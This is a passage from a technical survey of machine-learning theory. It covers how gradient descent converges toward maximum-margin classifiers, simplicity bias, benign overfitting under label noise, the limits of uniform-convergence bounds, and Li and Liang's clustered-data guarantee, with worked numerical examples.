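Soudry and colleagues use this slow turn to explain why it can help to continue training after the training error reaches zero. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data). Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, and the error on held-out images fell from 9.1 to 8.9 per cent. From epoch 50 to epoch 4,000, the held-out error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent while the held-out loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The theory predicts this combination for a linear model. As the weights grow, the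 loss on each example that the limiting separator misclassifies grows like log t, even if the number of such examples falls. A rising held-out loss is therefore a poor reason to stop training. The network isn't linear, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't confirm it.

In *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (2026), Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan study a longer delay in a linear model with a threshold weight b. They assume that the maximum-margin hyperplane passes through the origin, so the ideal classifier has b = 0. If one class has more support vectors than the other, b drifts away from zero and settles at a constant. The hyperplane's distance from the origin is |b|/‖w‖, which shrinks slowly because ‖w‖ grows only logarithmically. Test points very close to the boundary therefore stay misclassified for a time that grows exponentially with the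 final size of b.

In Vedantam and colleagues' experiments on two-dimensional data, accuracy on ordinary test points reached 100 per cent within about 100 epochs. Accuracy on test points close to the boundary rose, then dipped, and recovered only after about 100,000 epochs. When they trained a network to tell the digits 4 and 9 apart, the threshold of its output unit drifted in the predicted direction, but test accuracy stayed near 100 per cent throughout. The effect therefore matters only when many test points lie near the boundary. They note that it differs from the usual form of grokking, in which a network fits its training set long before it generalises at all.

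A larger step size makes the loss fall faster, but does not necessarily make the weights turn faster towards the maximum-margin separator. *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* (Musat and Boumal, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the direction of the weights converges to this separator for every constant step size, even when the loss oscillates at first. The paper's own theorem shows that, for linear classifiers with any number of classes and a given separable data set, gradient descent can reach any target loss within a fixed number of steps, at most about 4n/γ², if the step size is large enough. As the step size grows, the weights divided by the step size follow a version of the perceptron that processes all examples at once, which finds a perfect classifier in a bounded number of steps. Multiplying that classifier's weights by a huge step size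 makes the loss tiny.

A very low training loss is no evidence that the margin is close to its maximum. For the four points, with average cross-entropy loss and a step size of 100, a single step from zero gives the weights (25, 50) and a loss of about 7 × 10⁻¹². The weights still point in the direction (1, 2), which gives half the widest possible margin. The gradient is now so small that w₁ needs about 2.5 billion more steps to rise from 25 to 26.

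Increasing the step size during training also makes the loss fall faster. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) proves that a simple schedule of this kind makes the loss fall exponentially, without the oscillating phase. Much less is known for networks. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) notes that the theory of their implicit bias assumes small steps, and that existing analyses of large steps from initialisation assume linearly separable data.

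### What carries over to networks

A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L. ReLU and leaky ReLU networks without threshold terms have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. Scaling the weights of such a network changes the size of its output but none of its predictions, so the natural quantity to follow is the normalised margin,

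(smallest value of y·f(x) on the training set) / ‖θ‖^L,

where θ is the list of all the weights. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied how it changes once training has brought the total exponential loss below 1, which implies that every training example is on the correct side. They replace the smallest output by log(1/loss), which is close to it when the loss is small. This gives a smoothed margin, log(1/loss)/‖θ‖^L, and they prove that it never decreases under gradient flow.

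The proof splits the movement of θ into a part that lengthens it and a part that turns it. Homogeneity ensures that lengthening alone cannot lower the smoothed margin, and that any turning raises it. In symbols, with θ̂ for the direction of θ,

growth rate of log(margin) ≥ L · (turning speed of θ̂)² / (growth rate of log‖θ‖).

The margin has an upper limit, so this inequality also limits the total amount that θ̂ can turn. Therefore, at some arbitrarily late times, θ̂ barely turns relative to the growth of θ. Lyu and Li show that at such times the weights nearly satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for maximising the normalised margin, and that every limiting direction satisfies them exactly.

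The KKT conditions are first-order conditions, like the condition that the slope is zero at a maximum. For a linear classifier, they are sufficient for the widest margin because the problem is convex and has no local optima other than the best one. A network's outputs are not convex functions of its weights, so a direction that meets the conditions may have a margin far below the best one. Lyu and Li observe that cases in which gradient descent ends at such a direction are easy to construct. The theorem also assumes that training fits the data, and for ReLU networks it covers gradient flow but not steps of finite size.

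The normalised margin is measured relative to the length of the weights. Dividing it by the largest rate at which the output can change with the input gives a lower bound on the distance from an example to the decision boundary. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 epochs. With a constant learning rate, the normalised margin reached about 0.00018. With a learning rate that increased as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012, and the loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Longer training also made the networks noticeably more robust to small changes in the input.

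### When a network ends up linear

Stronger results need stronger assumptions about the data. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, assume that the training set is linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that for every example x with label y, it also contains −x with label −y. The four points above form such a set. The network has one hidden layer of m leaky ReLU units, and both layers are trained.

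On symmetric data, the network with the widest normalised margin is a linear classifier. Any network f can be replaced by the function ½(f(x) − f(−x)), which a network with twice as many units can compute with weights of the same total length. On each example, the new value of y·f is the average of the old values on x and −x, so the smallest value cannot fall. The new function is also linear, because the leaky ReLU satisfies σ(z) − σ(−z) = (1 + α)z. Lyu and colleagues use a further argument to show that a network with the widest margin must already be linear, with the same direction as the maximum-margin separator.

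They then prove that gradient flow gets there if the random starting weights are small enough. The proof follows three phases:

1. While the weights are tiny, the outputs are close to zero, all examples count equally, and the units do not affect one another. Each unit's component along μ, the average of y·x, grows fastest. Units with positive output weights turn towards μ and the others towards −μ.
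2. All the units in a group now point the same way, so the network behaves like one with just two units.
3. The two units turn from μ and −μ to the maximum-margin direction and its opposite, and the network becomes linear.

In the four-point example, μ points along (1, 2), the same direction in which the linear model's weights start. The proof fails if all the units land in the same group, which happens with probability 2^(−(m−1)), or 1 in 512 for m = 10 units. The argument also requires small starting weights. In an experiment by Sarussi and colleagues, large starting weights produced a curved boundary on separable data.

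The result also depends on symmetry. Lyu and colleagues show that adding three examples to any linearly separable set can make it fail. If w* is the unit vector in the maximum-margin direction, one new example lies far out along w*. The other two lie very close to the hyperplane and far from each other, on opposite sides of the centre. All three have the label +1. From small starting weights, the network still learns a straight boundary, with probability at least 1 − 2^(−m). But a network with a bent boundary now has a larger normalised margin, so gradient flow converges to the simpler function instead of one with a larger margin. The limit satisfies the KKT conditions, so those conditions do not guarantee the largest margin.

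Experiments suggest that networks become linear well outside the setting of the theorem. In *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits*, Snyder and Vishwanath (2019) trained fully connected ReLU networks of several sizes on points in the plane, using cross-entropy loss and no regularisation. When a line could separate the classes, the trained networks almost always behaved as linear classifiers, regardless of architecture. The boundary bent only when they added noisy training points.

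Snyder and Vishwanath also mapped where each hidden unit switches on or off. Larger networks had more of these switching lines, but the lines formed layers parallel to the decision boundary, and few crossed it. A deep network's output was therefore a more complicated function than a shallow network's, but its classifier was just as simple. The VC dimension of their nine-layer network over all possible weights is about one million, compared with 3 for lines in the plane. They conclude that a strong enough assumption about the training data is sufficient for generalisation.

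That conclusion is right if training on separable data always produces a linear classifier, because the bound for lines then applies. A result that holds "almost always" in two dimensions does not guarantee this. The experiments show that the effect does not depend on having two layers or leaky units, but they do not identify the starting weights or data for which it would fail.

### What a preference for simple separators costs

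Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple functions before, or instead of, complicated ones. It helps when the simple function is the right one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses constructed data sets in which several features of varying simplicity predict the label. A feature counts as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to use it. A "linear" feature needs one threshold, while a "5-slab" feature needs four because the two classes alternate across five bands.

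One data set had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each sufficient on its own for perfect classification. Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network used by shuffling their values across the test examples. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the five-slab features together had no effect on its predictions and almost none on its confidence. The result was the same with 249 complex features and a network of 2,000 hidden units. Networks trained without the linear feature did learn the others, so a lack of capacity or training examples doesn't explain why the original network didn't use them.

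The same happened with images that had an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, always a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a two-layer ReLU network and data with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and many uninformative ones. After a constant number of steps, the test error is close to zero, and the weights on the linear feature are about √d times as large as those on the 3-slab feature, where d is the number of inputs. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a more general definition of the bias for such networks.

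A guarantee of low test error, such as that of Brutzkus and colleagues, holds for this data because the simple feature stays reliable within the training distribution. But the network fails if that feature changes. Even a small change to it is enough to flip the network's prediction, whereas a classifier that used all d features would have a margin of order √d. The preference for simplicity therefore makes the margin smaller here. This is consistent with Lyu and Li's theorem, which allows limits with a poor margin and describes a limit that training approaches very slowly.

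Simplicity bias can even raise the error on the original distribution. In another experiment, the linear feature was noisy and could predict at most 95 per cent of labels, while each of the 7-slab features could predict all of them. The networks used only the noisy feature, even after Shah and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. Test accuracy was between 94.0 and 94.9 per cent. Training accuracy was at least 98.4 per cent, so the networks had memorised many of the training examples that the noisy feature got wrong instead of learning the better features. This data set is not linearly separable, so the theorems that assume separability do not cover it.

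These data sets are artificial, and real features rarely divide so cleanly into simple and complex. However, *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that even with balanced data and no planted shortcut, networks did worse on groups of examples that were more complex for them.

Maximising the margin exactly does not solve the problem either. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a linear model with one core feature of size a, which is always reliable, and shortcut features of sizes b₁ to b_k, which agree with the label in training but may not do so later. If the training data contain no exceptions, every example is the label y times the same vector (a, b₁, …, b_k), and the maximum-margin weights are proportional to that vector. When all the shortcuts reverse, the prediction is correct only if a² exceeds b₁² + … + b_k². With a = 1 and three shortcuts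 of size 0.6, the sum is 1.08, so the classifier is wrong on every such example, although the core feature alone would classify them all correctly. The maximum-margin classifier spreads its weight over every linear feature, whereas the networks of Shah and colleagues ignore the complex ones, but neither can select features by whether they will stay reliable.

### Other optimisers, other margins

The separator that a training method converges to depends on how the method measures the size of a step. Gradient descent uses ordinary Euclidean length. In Soudry and colleagues' experiments, adding momentum or using SGD did not change the limit. Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradient, separated the training points perfectly but was still at a different separator after two million epochs. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, maximises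 a margin defined by the sum of the weights' absolute values. For AdaGrad, a relative of Adam, the limiting direction can depend on the starting point and the step size.

Muon, a recent optimiser for large networks, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026) studies an idealised version, called spectral gradient descent, for linear classifiers whose inputs are matrices. At each step, spectral gradient descent keeps the gradient's singular directions but sets all its non-zero singular values to 1. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along certain perpendicular directions. Earlier work showed that this method maximises the margin relative to the spectral norm, the largest singular value of the weight matrix.

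The method can be applied to the four points by writing each one as a 2 × 2 matrix with its coordinates on the diagonal. Both diagonal entries of the update are positive, and the method sets both to 1, so the weights always point along (1, 1). With gradient descent, the weights end up pointing along (2, 1), and the two classifiers disagree about the new point at (1, −1.8). The spectral margin alone does not determine the direction of the weights, because every direction from (2, 1) to (1, 1) attains the maximum.

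Which limit generalises better depends on the data. Braun and colleagues give each input a signal that all examples of its class share, plus a pattern of its own that is useless for prediction but makes memorisation possible. In one simulation, they used 100 training examples and flipped each label with probability 45 per cent. When the individual patterns shared a common direction, spectral gradient descent classified new examples almost perfectly and gradient descent did little better than guessing. When the patterns pointed in many different directions, gradient descent did much better. Both methods fitted all the training labels after a single step. They also prove that, in both settings, the first step of spectral gradient descent can fit the flipped labels and generalise well, and that further training can make its predictions worse.

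## Separable data with wrong labels

The theorems on separable data assume that every label is correct, but real training sets contain mistakes. Suppose that a hyperplane separates the two classes and that an annotator then flips a random share q of the labels. No classifier can have a test error below q, because a share q of the test labels is wrong too. No hyperplane separates this distribution, but some hyperplane usually still separates the training sample in high dimensions. Gradient descent then approaches the maximum-margin separator of a partly mislabelled sample.

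Benign overfitting means that a classifier fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and still has a test error close to q. In 2022, Neil Mallinar and colleagues distinguished it from catastrophic overfitting, in which the classifier does about as badly as guessing, and tempered overfitting, which lies between the two. A rule that copies the label of the nearest training example is tempered. Its test error approaches 2q(1 − q) as the number of examples grows, which is 18 per cent if q is 10 per cent. According to *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026), classifiers that fit every label store the same amount of label noise but differ in how much of it affects their predictions on new inputs.

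The margin bounds for separable samples cannot establish benign overfitting. They are upper bounds on a test error of at least q, so they are also at least q, and they are close to useless in the high-dimensional examples below.

### How the noise absorbs a wrong label

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions*, explain the mechanism with two opposite clusters. An example is μ + z if its true label is +1 and −μ + z if its true label is −1. The vector μ is the signal that all examples share, and z is noise with d independent coordinates of variance 1. The simplest classifier adds up the examples, each multiplied by its given label. With A correct labels and B wrong ones, its weights are

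w = (A − B)μ + y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + … + y_nz_n.

The table breaks y(w·x) into its parts for a training set of 100 examples, ten of them mislabelled, each with a million coordinates and a signal of length 30. If the total is positive, the classifier outputs y, which is the given label for training examples and the true label for new ones.

| Part of y(w·x) | Correctly labelled training example | Mislabelled training example | New example |
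|---|---|---|---|
| Shared signal, 80 × 30² | +72,000 | −72,000 | +72,000 |
| The example's own noise, ‖z‖² | about +1,000,000 | about +1,000,000 | none |
| Everything else, typical size | ±10,000 | ±10,000 | ±10,000 |

The classifier fits each wrong label because w includes that example's own noise vector, whose dot product with itself is very large. A new example has a different noise vector, which is nearly perpendicular to all those in w. The new example's total is 72,000, give or take 10,000, so the classifier gets its true label wrong about once in a trillion cases.

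To fit the wrong labels, the own-noise term d must exceed the signal term, which is of order n‖μ‖². To classify new examples correctly, the signal term must exceed the accumulated noise, which is of order √(nd), so n‖μ‖⁴ must be much larger than d. In the example, ‖μ‖² is 900, well within the required range of 100 to 10,000. With only 10,000 coordinates, the own-noise term would be about 10,000, too small for the sum to fit the wrong labels. A training method could then fit them only by giving the mislabelled examples extra weight.

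### Guarantees for trained networks

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, proved that gradient descent on a two-layer network behaves in this way. The data are two opposite clusters with noise of a fairly general kind, and an adversary may choose which labels to corrupt, up to a small constant share q. The activation is a leaky ReLU with its corner smoothed, and gradient descent trains only the first layer, with the logistic (cross-entropy) loss, small steps and even smaller starting weights. The number of coordinates must satisfy

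d ≥ C · max(n‖μ‖², n² log(n/δ)),

where C is a large constant that the theorem does not specify, and ‖μ‖² must be at least C log(n/δ). With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the network then fits every training label, its training loss falls as low as one likes, and its test error is at most

q + 2e^(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)).

The bound holds at any width. For random label flips and Gaussian noise, no method can improve on it except in the constant in the exponent.

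An example's effect on the weights depends on its loss, so a few mislabelled examples could have most of the influence on training if their losses stayed high long after the others had fallen. The proof rules this out by showing that all the losses fall at roughly the same rate, because the data has so many dimensions that the examples are nearly perpendicular to one another. The weights move far from their starting point in the first step, so the tangent kernel does not describe this training.

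The 2023 paper by Frei and colleagues works from the KKT conditions that Lyu and Li derived for the limit of gradient flow, rather than following the training steps, and derives what they imply when examples are nearly perpendicular. For a linear classifier, the conditions require that w = λ₁y₁x₁ + … + λₙyₙxₙ, where no λᵢ is negative and λᵢ is positive only if yᵢ(w·xᵢ) = 1. Suppose that all examples have the same length and that ‖x‖² is at least 10n times the largest overlap |xᵢ·xⱼ| between two of them.

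1. Take the example with the largest λ. Its own term contributes λ‖x‖² to y(w·x), and all the others together can remove at most a tenth of that. The total must be exactly 1, so λ‖x‖² is at most 1.11.
2. For any other example, the total must be at least 1 and the others can supply at most 0.11, so its own term λ‖x‖² is at least 0.89.

No example, mislabelled or not, has more than 1.25 times the weight of any other, so the maximum-margin classifier is close to the plain sum in the table. This step is also why the required dimension contains n², since the overlap between two noise vectors is of order √d, and n of them together stay well below d only if d is much larger than n².

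For the leaky ReLU network, the decision boundary is again a hyperplane given by a weighted sum of the examples, but the weights can now differ by a factor of about 1/α², where α is the smaller slope of the activation. The theorem holds for noise rates up to 49 per cent for the linear classifier and 0.49α² for the network, which is 12 per cent when α = 0.5 and half a per cent when α = 0.1. The result doesn't depend on the network's width or starting weights.

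Frei and colleagues apply this to k nearly perpendicular clusters, each with its own label. The required dimension is the same as in the 2022 theorem, and n must be at least of order k² log(k/δ). If the cluster centres have length ‖μ‖, the error exceeds q by at most e^(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Ck²d)). They also cover Gaussian data in which the sign of a single high-variance coordinate determines the label. If that coordinate has variance d^(3/4) and the rest have variance 1, d must be at least of order n⁴, and the error exceeds q by an amount of order d^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

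### Clusters that no hyperplane separates

In all these results the true classes are linearly separable, and in the 2023 paper the trained network also has a linear boundary. *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gave the first proof of benign overfitting by a network on classes that are not linearly separable. The positive class has clusters around μ₁ and −μ₁, and the negative class has clusters around μ₂ and −μ₂, with μ₁ and μ₂ perpendicular and equally long. A linear classifier gets half of the new examples wrong because it gives opposite labels to the two centres of each class. Gradient descent trains the first layer of a ReLU network, and a small constant share of the training labels is wrong.

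The network passes through two states:

- After a single step, it fits all n training labels, and its error on new examples is close to 50 per cent.
- From about n^0.01 steps (times a constant) until √n steps, it still fits all the labels, but its error on correctly labelled new examples is at most e^(−cn^2.01) for some constant c.

The starting weights are so small that the first step outweighs them. Each unit becomes a sum of the examples that activated it, and across many units these sums average out to the linear classifier w = y₁x₁ + … + y_nx_n. In high dimensions this classifier fits any labels, by the own-noise mechanism, but the signals of opposite clusters almost cancel, leaving a small chance imbalance. For example, a positive unit might start out active on slightly more examples from μ₁ than from −μ₁, and its component along μ₁ then grows with every step. The components of the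 negative units along μ₁ grow much more slowly, because correctly labelled examples from the two opposite clusters push them in opposite directions. After enough steps the positive units dominate the output near ±μ₁, and the negative units dominate near ±μ₂.

This is a proved case of grokking without the weight decay that earlier accounts had found crucial, but it holds only under severe conditions. The theorem requires d ≥ Cn²‖μ‖² and ‖μ‖² ≥ Cn^0.51√d, so d must be at least of order n^5.02. For 100 examples, that is about 11 billion coordinates, ignoring constants. The guarantee also ends after √n steps, or ten steps for 100 examples, because the proof relies on the losses of all examples staying almost equal. Xu and colleagues leave open what happens with longer training.

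### Where overfitting stops being harmless

These theorems require too high a dimension to apply to ordinary data. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 coordinates. Even without constants and logarithms, the requirement d ≥ n² would allow only about 55 training pictures, and 50,000 pictures would need 2.5 billion coordinates. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all results on benign overfitting in networks need a dimension well above the number of examples, whereas a fixed dimension is often more realistic.

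*Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) proves that high dimension is not strictly necessary. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of fixed dimension, and gradient flow reaches zero training error while the test error approaches the best possible. However, the network includes special units that are active at the start of training only on tiny patches of the sphere. The trained network is a smooth function plus narrow spikes that fit what the smooth part gets wrong. The spikes serve the same purpose as the separate noise directions in high dimensions, but the designer has to build them in.

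When the dimension is high enough, the strength of the signal determines whether a classifier that fits wrong labels still generalises. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, found a previously unknown phase transition in the error bounds for maximum-margin classifiers trained on noisy labels, and proved benign overfitting under much weaker assumptions about the inputs. *Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (2025) concludes that the boundary between benign and harmful overfitting in transformers depends on the signal-to-noise ratio and the number of examples, but not on the share of flipped labels. This can hold only while the share is clearly below one half, since at one half the labels carry no information. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a sharp transition,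 but in its model a network can exploit noise that is specific to the data, and it gains more from this when the data have a long tail of rare cases.

Tempered overfitting seems to be the usual outcome in practice. Madhow and Wang note that experiments on noisy data typically find it, and their own bound is consistent with this. When they extend their guarantee for randomly chosen weights to corrupted labels, the bound levels off as n grows instead of falling to zero, at a floor proportional to the share of corrupted labels times the network's width. Because this is an upper bound, it does not prove that the error is that high.

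Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30 per cent of the labels wrong. The largest, with six hidden layers, learned only the correctly labelled pictures for the first 100 epochs. It then began to fit the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000 before falling. The two smaller networks fitted the wrong labels just as well after up to a million epochs, but their test loss never had this later fall, so a perfect fit does not by itself make overfitting benign. Kubo and colleagues call the largest network's final state benign, although a falling test loss does not establish that the error is near-optimal.

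They also compared the networks' average internal activations for correctly labelled and mislabelled pictures of the same class. In the layers near the output, the two averages moved apart during training. In the two larger networks, correctly classified test pictures stayed close to the correctly labelled group and away from the mislabelled one, much as the signal-plus-noise geometry would suggest. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) derives the same order, correct labels first and wrong ones later, for data made of a signal and noise. This order is the usual argument for stopping training early, but according to *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026), earlier work gave no exact criterion for when fitting the remaining wrong labels stops being harmful.

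An exact fit can be harmful even when every label is correct. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) studies linear regression with labels that depend on one signal direction of variance s, while d further directions contain only noise of variance 1. Take s = 100, d = 50,000 and a single training example. The shortest predictor that fits its label exactly does so almost entirely through the example's own noise, and its coefficient on the signal is only 0.2 per cent of the correct value. Scaling the predictor up to correct that coefficient would make its output on the training example about 500 times the label. With n examples, the shortest exact fit predicts well only when n is much larger than d/s, which is 500 here, while the best combination of the training examples starts to predict well at about d/s², which is 5. Classification is less affected because a shrunken signal still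 has the right sign.

### Why uniform convergence fails

The stored noise is also a problem for uniform convergence, the standard way of proving that a classifier generalises. A uniform convergence bound states that, for nearly every training set, the training and test errors are close for all classifiers in some class at once. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity yield such bounds. After the random-label experiments, many theorists tried to keep the method usable by restricting the class to networks with small weights, hoping that training on real data stays within it.

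Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, first checked how such bounds behave. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, one example at a time, until the correct output exceeded every other by at least 10 on 99 per cent of the training images. The test error fell as n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training images, but the weights grew so fast with n that two leading bounds increased at least as fast as n^0.68. Doubling the training set cut the error by about a quarter and raised the bounds by at least 60 per cent. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

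They then asked whether a smaller class could help, and took the smallest one that still gives a valid bound. It contains only the classifiers that the training method produces, after leaving out an unlucky fraction δ of the possible training sets. Even this bound can be nearly vacuous for a linear classifier trained on correct labels.

Each input in the example has a few signal coordinates, equal to 2yu for a fixed vector u of length 1/√n, and d noise coordinates, each with variance 32/d. Training takes one gradient step from zero, which again gives w = y₁x₁ + … + y_nx_n. The signal part of w contributes 4n‖u‖² = 4 to y(w·x) for every input, and the input's own noise contributes about 32 if the input was in the training set. The noise of the other training inputs adds a random term with standard deviation 32√(n/d), which is 1 if d = 1,024n. So y(w·x) is about 36 on a training input and about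 4 on a new one, and the classifier labels both correctly.

Now reverse the sign of the noise coordinates in every training example and keep the signal and the label. The classifier's output becomes 4 − 32 = −28, and it gets the whole flipped dataset wrong. Yet this dataset is not unusual, because Gaussian noise is symmetric and the flipped version is exactly as probable as the original. That defeats any attempt to exclude it:

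1. The bound may leave out a share δ of the datasets, at most a quarter, but it must leave out the same ones for every classifier.
2. A random training set S falls among the excluded ones with probability at most δ, and so does its flipped version S′.
3. Some S therefore remains for which S′ also remains, the classifier trained on S has a test error of at most ε, and that classifier has an error of 100 per cent on S′.

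The bound must cover this pair, so it is at least 1 − ε, even though the true gap between training and test error is at most ε. The theorem requires d to exceed n only by a logarithmic factor, far less than the n² that the benign-overfitting theorems require.

In the second example, the inputs have no separate noise coordinates. The two classes lie on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 around the same centre, in 1,000 dimensions. Nagarajan and Kolter used SGD with batches of 64 to train a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on between 4,096 and 65,536 points. The test error fell roughly as 1/√n, or by a factor of about four over this range. To build the bad dataset, they moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. Since both classes are uniform on their spheres, this dataset again has the same distribution as a fresh training set. The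 network misclassified all of it, even with 60,000 training points. Slices through the input space show that the decision boundary bulges past the other sphere near each training point but runs between the spheres near most new points. The misclassification was found by experiment rather than proved, but given that finding, the rest of the argument is the same as in the first example.

### Which arguments survive

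These results rule out two-sided uniform convergence as an explanation in particular settings without explicit regularisation. Nagarajan and Kolter only conjecture that deep networks in general combine a simple overall boundary with many tiny distortions. On the site of their research group, Locus Lab, they acknowledge that one-sided bounds, which need only limit how far the test error exceeds the training error, work in their examples. However, the existing tools are two-sided, including PAC-Bayes bounds, which compare a randomised classifier with a distribution fixed in advance.

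The 16.6 per cent bound on CIFAR-10 error that Wilson cites is consistent with all of this. A network whose description is short enough to give a small bound cannot fail completely on a typical dataset, so it is not one of these examples. In the linear example, setting the noise part of w to zero would give a classifier with very few weights and a good bound, but that bound would not apply to the classifier that training produced.

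The argument does not apply to sample compression, which covers only classifiers built from a few examples of the given training set. The classifier trained on S is therefore not among the candidates for S′. But compression gives no useful guarantee here either, since the weights depend on all n examples. It also can't establish benign overfitting, because nearly perpendicular data make every example a support vector, so the classifier again depends on all of them.

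Stability arguments fit the geometry better. In the linear example with d = 1,024n, removing one training example changes the output on a typical new input by about 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 examples, whereas the output itself is about 4. The classifier trained on the remaining examples also labels the removed one correctly. Nagarajan and Kolter name stability as a promising approach for this reason. The measure has to average over inputs, however, because the output at the removed example drops from 36 to 4. The benign-overfitting theorems calculate the test error directly from the trained weights, which requires detailed assumptions about the distribution of the data.

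## Classes made of small, well-separated clusters

The XOR theorem of Xu and colleagues requires inputs to have at least on the order of n⁵ coordinates. Five years earlier, Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data*, proved a guarantee for XOR-like classes that does not depend on the number of coordinates. Their guarantee assumes that every label is correct and otherwise restricts only the distances between inputs.

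### What the condition requires

There are k classes, and each class consists of l clusters. A cluster can be any probability distribution on a small region. The condition has three parts:

- Every input has length 1.
- Inputs from different classes are at least δ apart.
- Inputs from the same cluster are at most δ/(8l) apart.

Clusters of the same class may touch or overlap. Li and Liang have handwriting in mind, where some people write the digit 1 as a plain stroke, some slant it and some add a flag, and each style forms a cluster. The more clusters each class has, the smaller each cluster must be. With two clusters per class, a cluster's diameter can be at most a sixteenth of the gap between classes, and with ten, at most an eightieth.

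Their example has four discs of diameter 0.1 at the corners of a square with sides of length 2. The discs at (0, 0) and (2, 2) form one class, and those at (0, 2) and (2, 0) form the other. The nearest points of opposite classes are 1.9 apart, so the ratio of diameter to gap is 0.1/1.9, or 0.053, which is below the limit of 1/16 = 0.0625. Each class is 2.93 across, which is too wide to be treated as a single cluster. As with Xu and colleagues' XOR clusters, no straight line separates the classes, because the diagonal joining the centres of one class crosses the diagonal joining the centres of the other.

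These points do not have length 1, and no rescaling can give (0, 0) that length. The usual remedy is to append a constant coordinate of 1 to every input and then divide the input by its length. This works if the square is first centred at the origin. The gap is then 1.11 and the clusters have a diameter of 0.058, so the ratio is 0.052. The diagonals still cross, so there is still no separating hyperplane. Without centring, the ratio is about 0.15, well over the limit, because the division shrinks the far corners more than the near one. A constant of 10 would bring the ratio back down to 0.054, but the gap would be only 0.18, and the guarantee gets much weaker as δ shrinks.

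### The guarantee

The network has m hidden ReLU units and k outputs, one per class, and predicts the class with the largest output. The output weights are random and stay fixed. The hidden weights start as random numbers of typical size 1/√m, and SGD trains them with the cross-entropy loss, using each example only once. For any target error ε, a wide enough network reaches that error with high probability. The required width, the batch size and the number of steps are all polynomial in k, l, 1/δ and 1/ε. Making the network wider than necessary adds only factors of log m to the training time.

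The polynomials have high degrees. In the proof, the number of steps is of the order of (kl)¹⁰/(δ⁶ε¹²), leaving out logarithms, and so is the batch size. The number of examples is the product of the two,

(kl)²⁰/(δ¹²ε²⁴),

and the required width is of the same order. For the centred XOR clusters and a target error of 10 per cent, this comes to about 3 × 10³⁵ hidden units and as many examples. With the gap of 0.18 it would be about two billion times more. A nearest-neighbour rule, by contrast, is right on every new input from a cluster that it has already seen. The theorem is therefore of no use for predicting how many examples a network needs. It does establish which properties of the data are enough, and the number of input coordinates is not among them.

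The theorem also covers memorisation. Li and Liang note that each of N training inputs can count as its own cluster, with diameter zero. SGD can then fit any labels if the width is a large enough polynomial in N and 1/δ′, where δ′ is the smallest distance between two inputs. A network of that width can still learn clustered data, and the number of examples it needs depends on k, l, δ and ε, and only logarithmically on the width. Zhang and colleagues observed both memorisation and generalisation in their experiments on CIFAR-10. Random labels break the cluster condition because they give different labels to inputs in the same cluster, which leaves almost no gap between the classes.

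### Why training behaves as if the units were frozen

The proof compares the network with a simpler one in which each hidden unit stays either on or off for a given input. The proof is easiest to follow when each cluster is a single point and every step uses the exact loss.

1. *Few units switch.* Each unit's gradient has a bounded size, so after t steps with learning rate η its weights have moved by at most about ηt. A unit can switch for an input only if its weighted sum started closer to zero than that. The learning rate shrinks like 1/m as the network gets wider, while the number of steps stays about the same. The starting sums are of size 1/√m, so the share of units that switch falls like 1/√m.
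2. *The two gradients match.* For every unit that has not switched, the true gradient equals the gradient computed with the on/off states from the start of training. With these states fixed, the network's output is linear in its weights, and the loss has no bad local minima. The same idea underlies the tangent kernel.
3. *The gradient stays large while the error is large.* If the network makes an error of size v on some cluster, a share of at least about δ/(kl) of the units have a gradient of at least about vδ/(kl).
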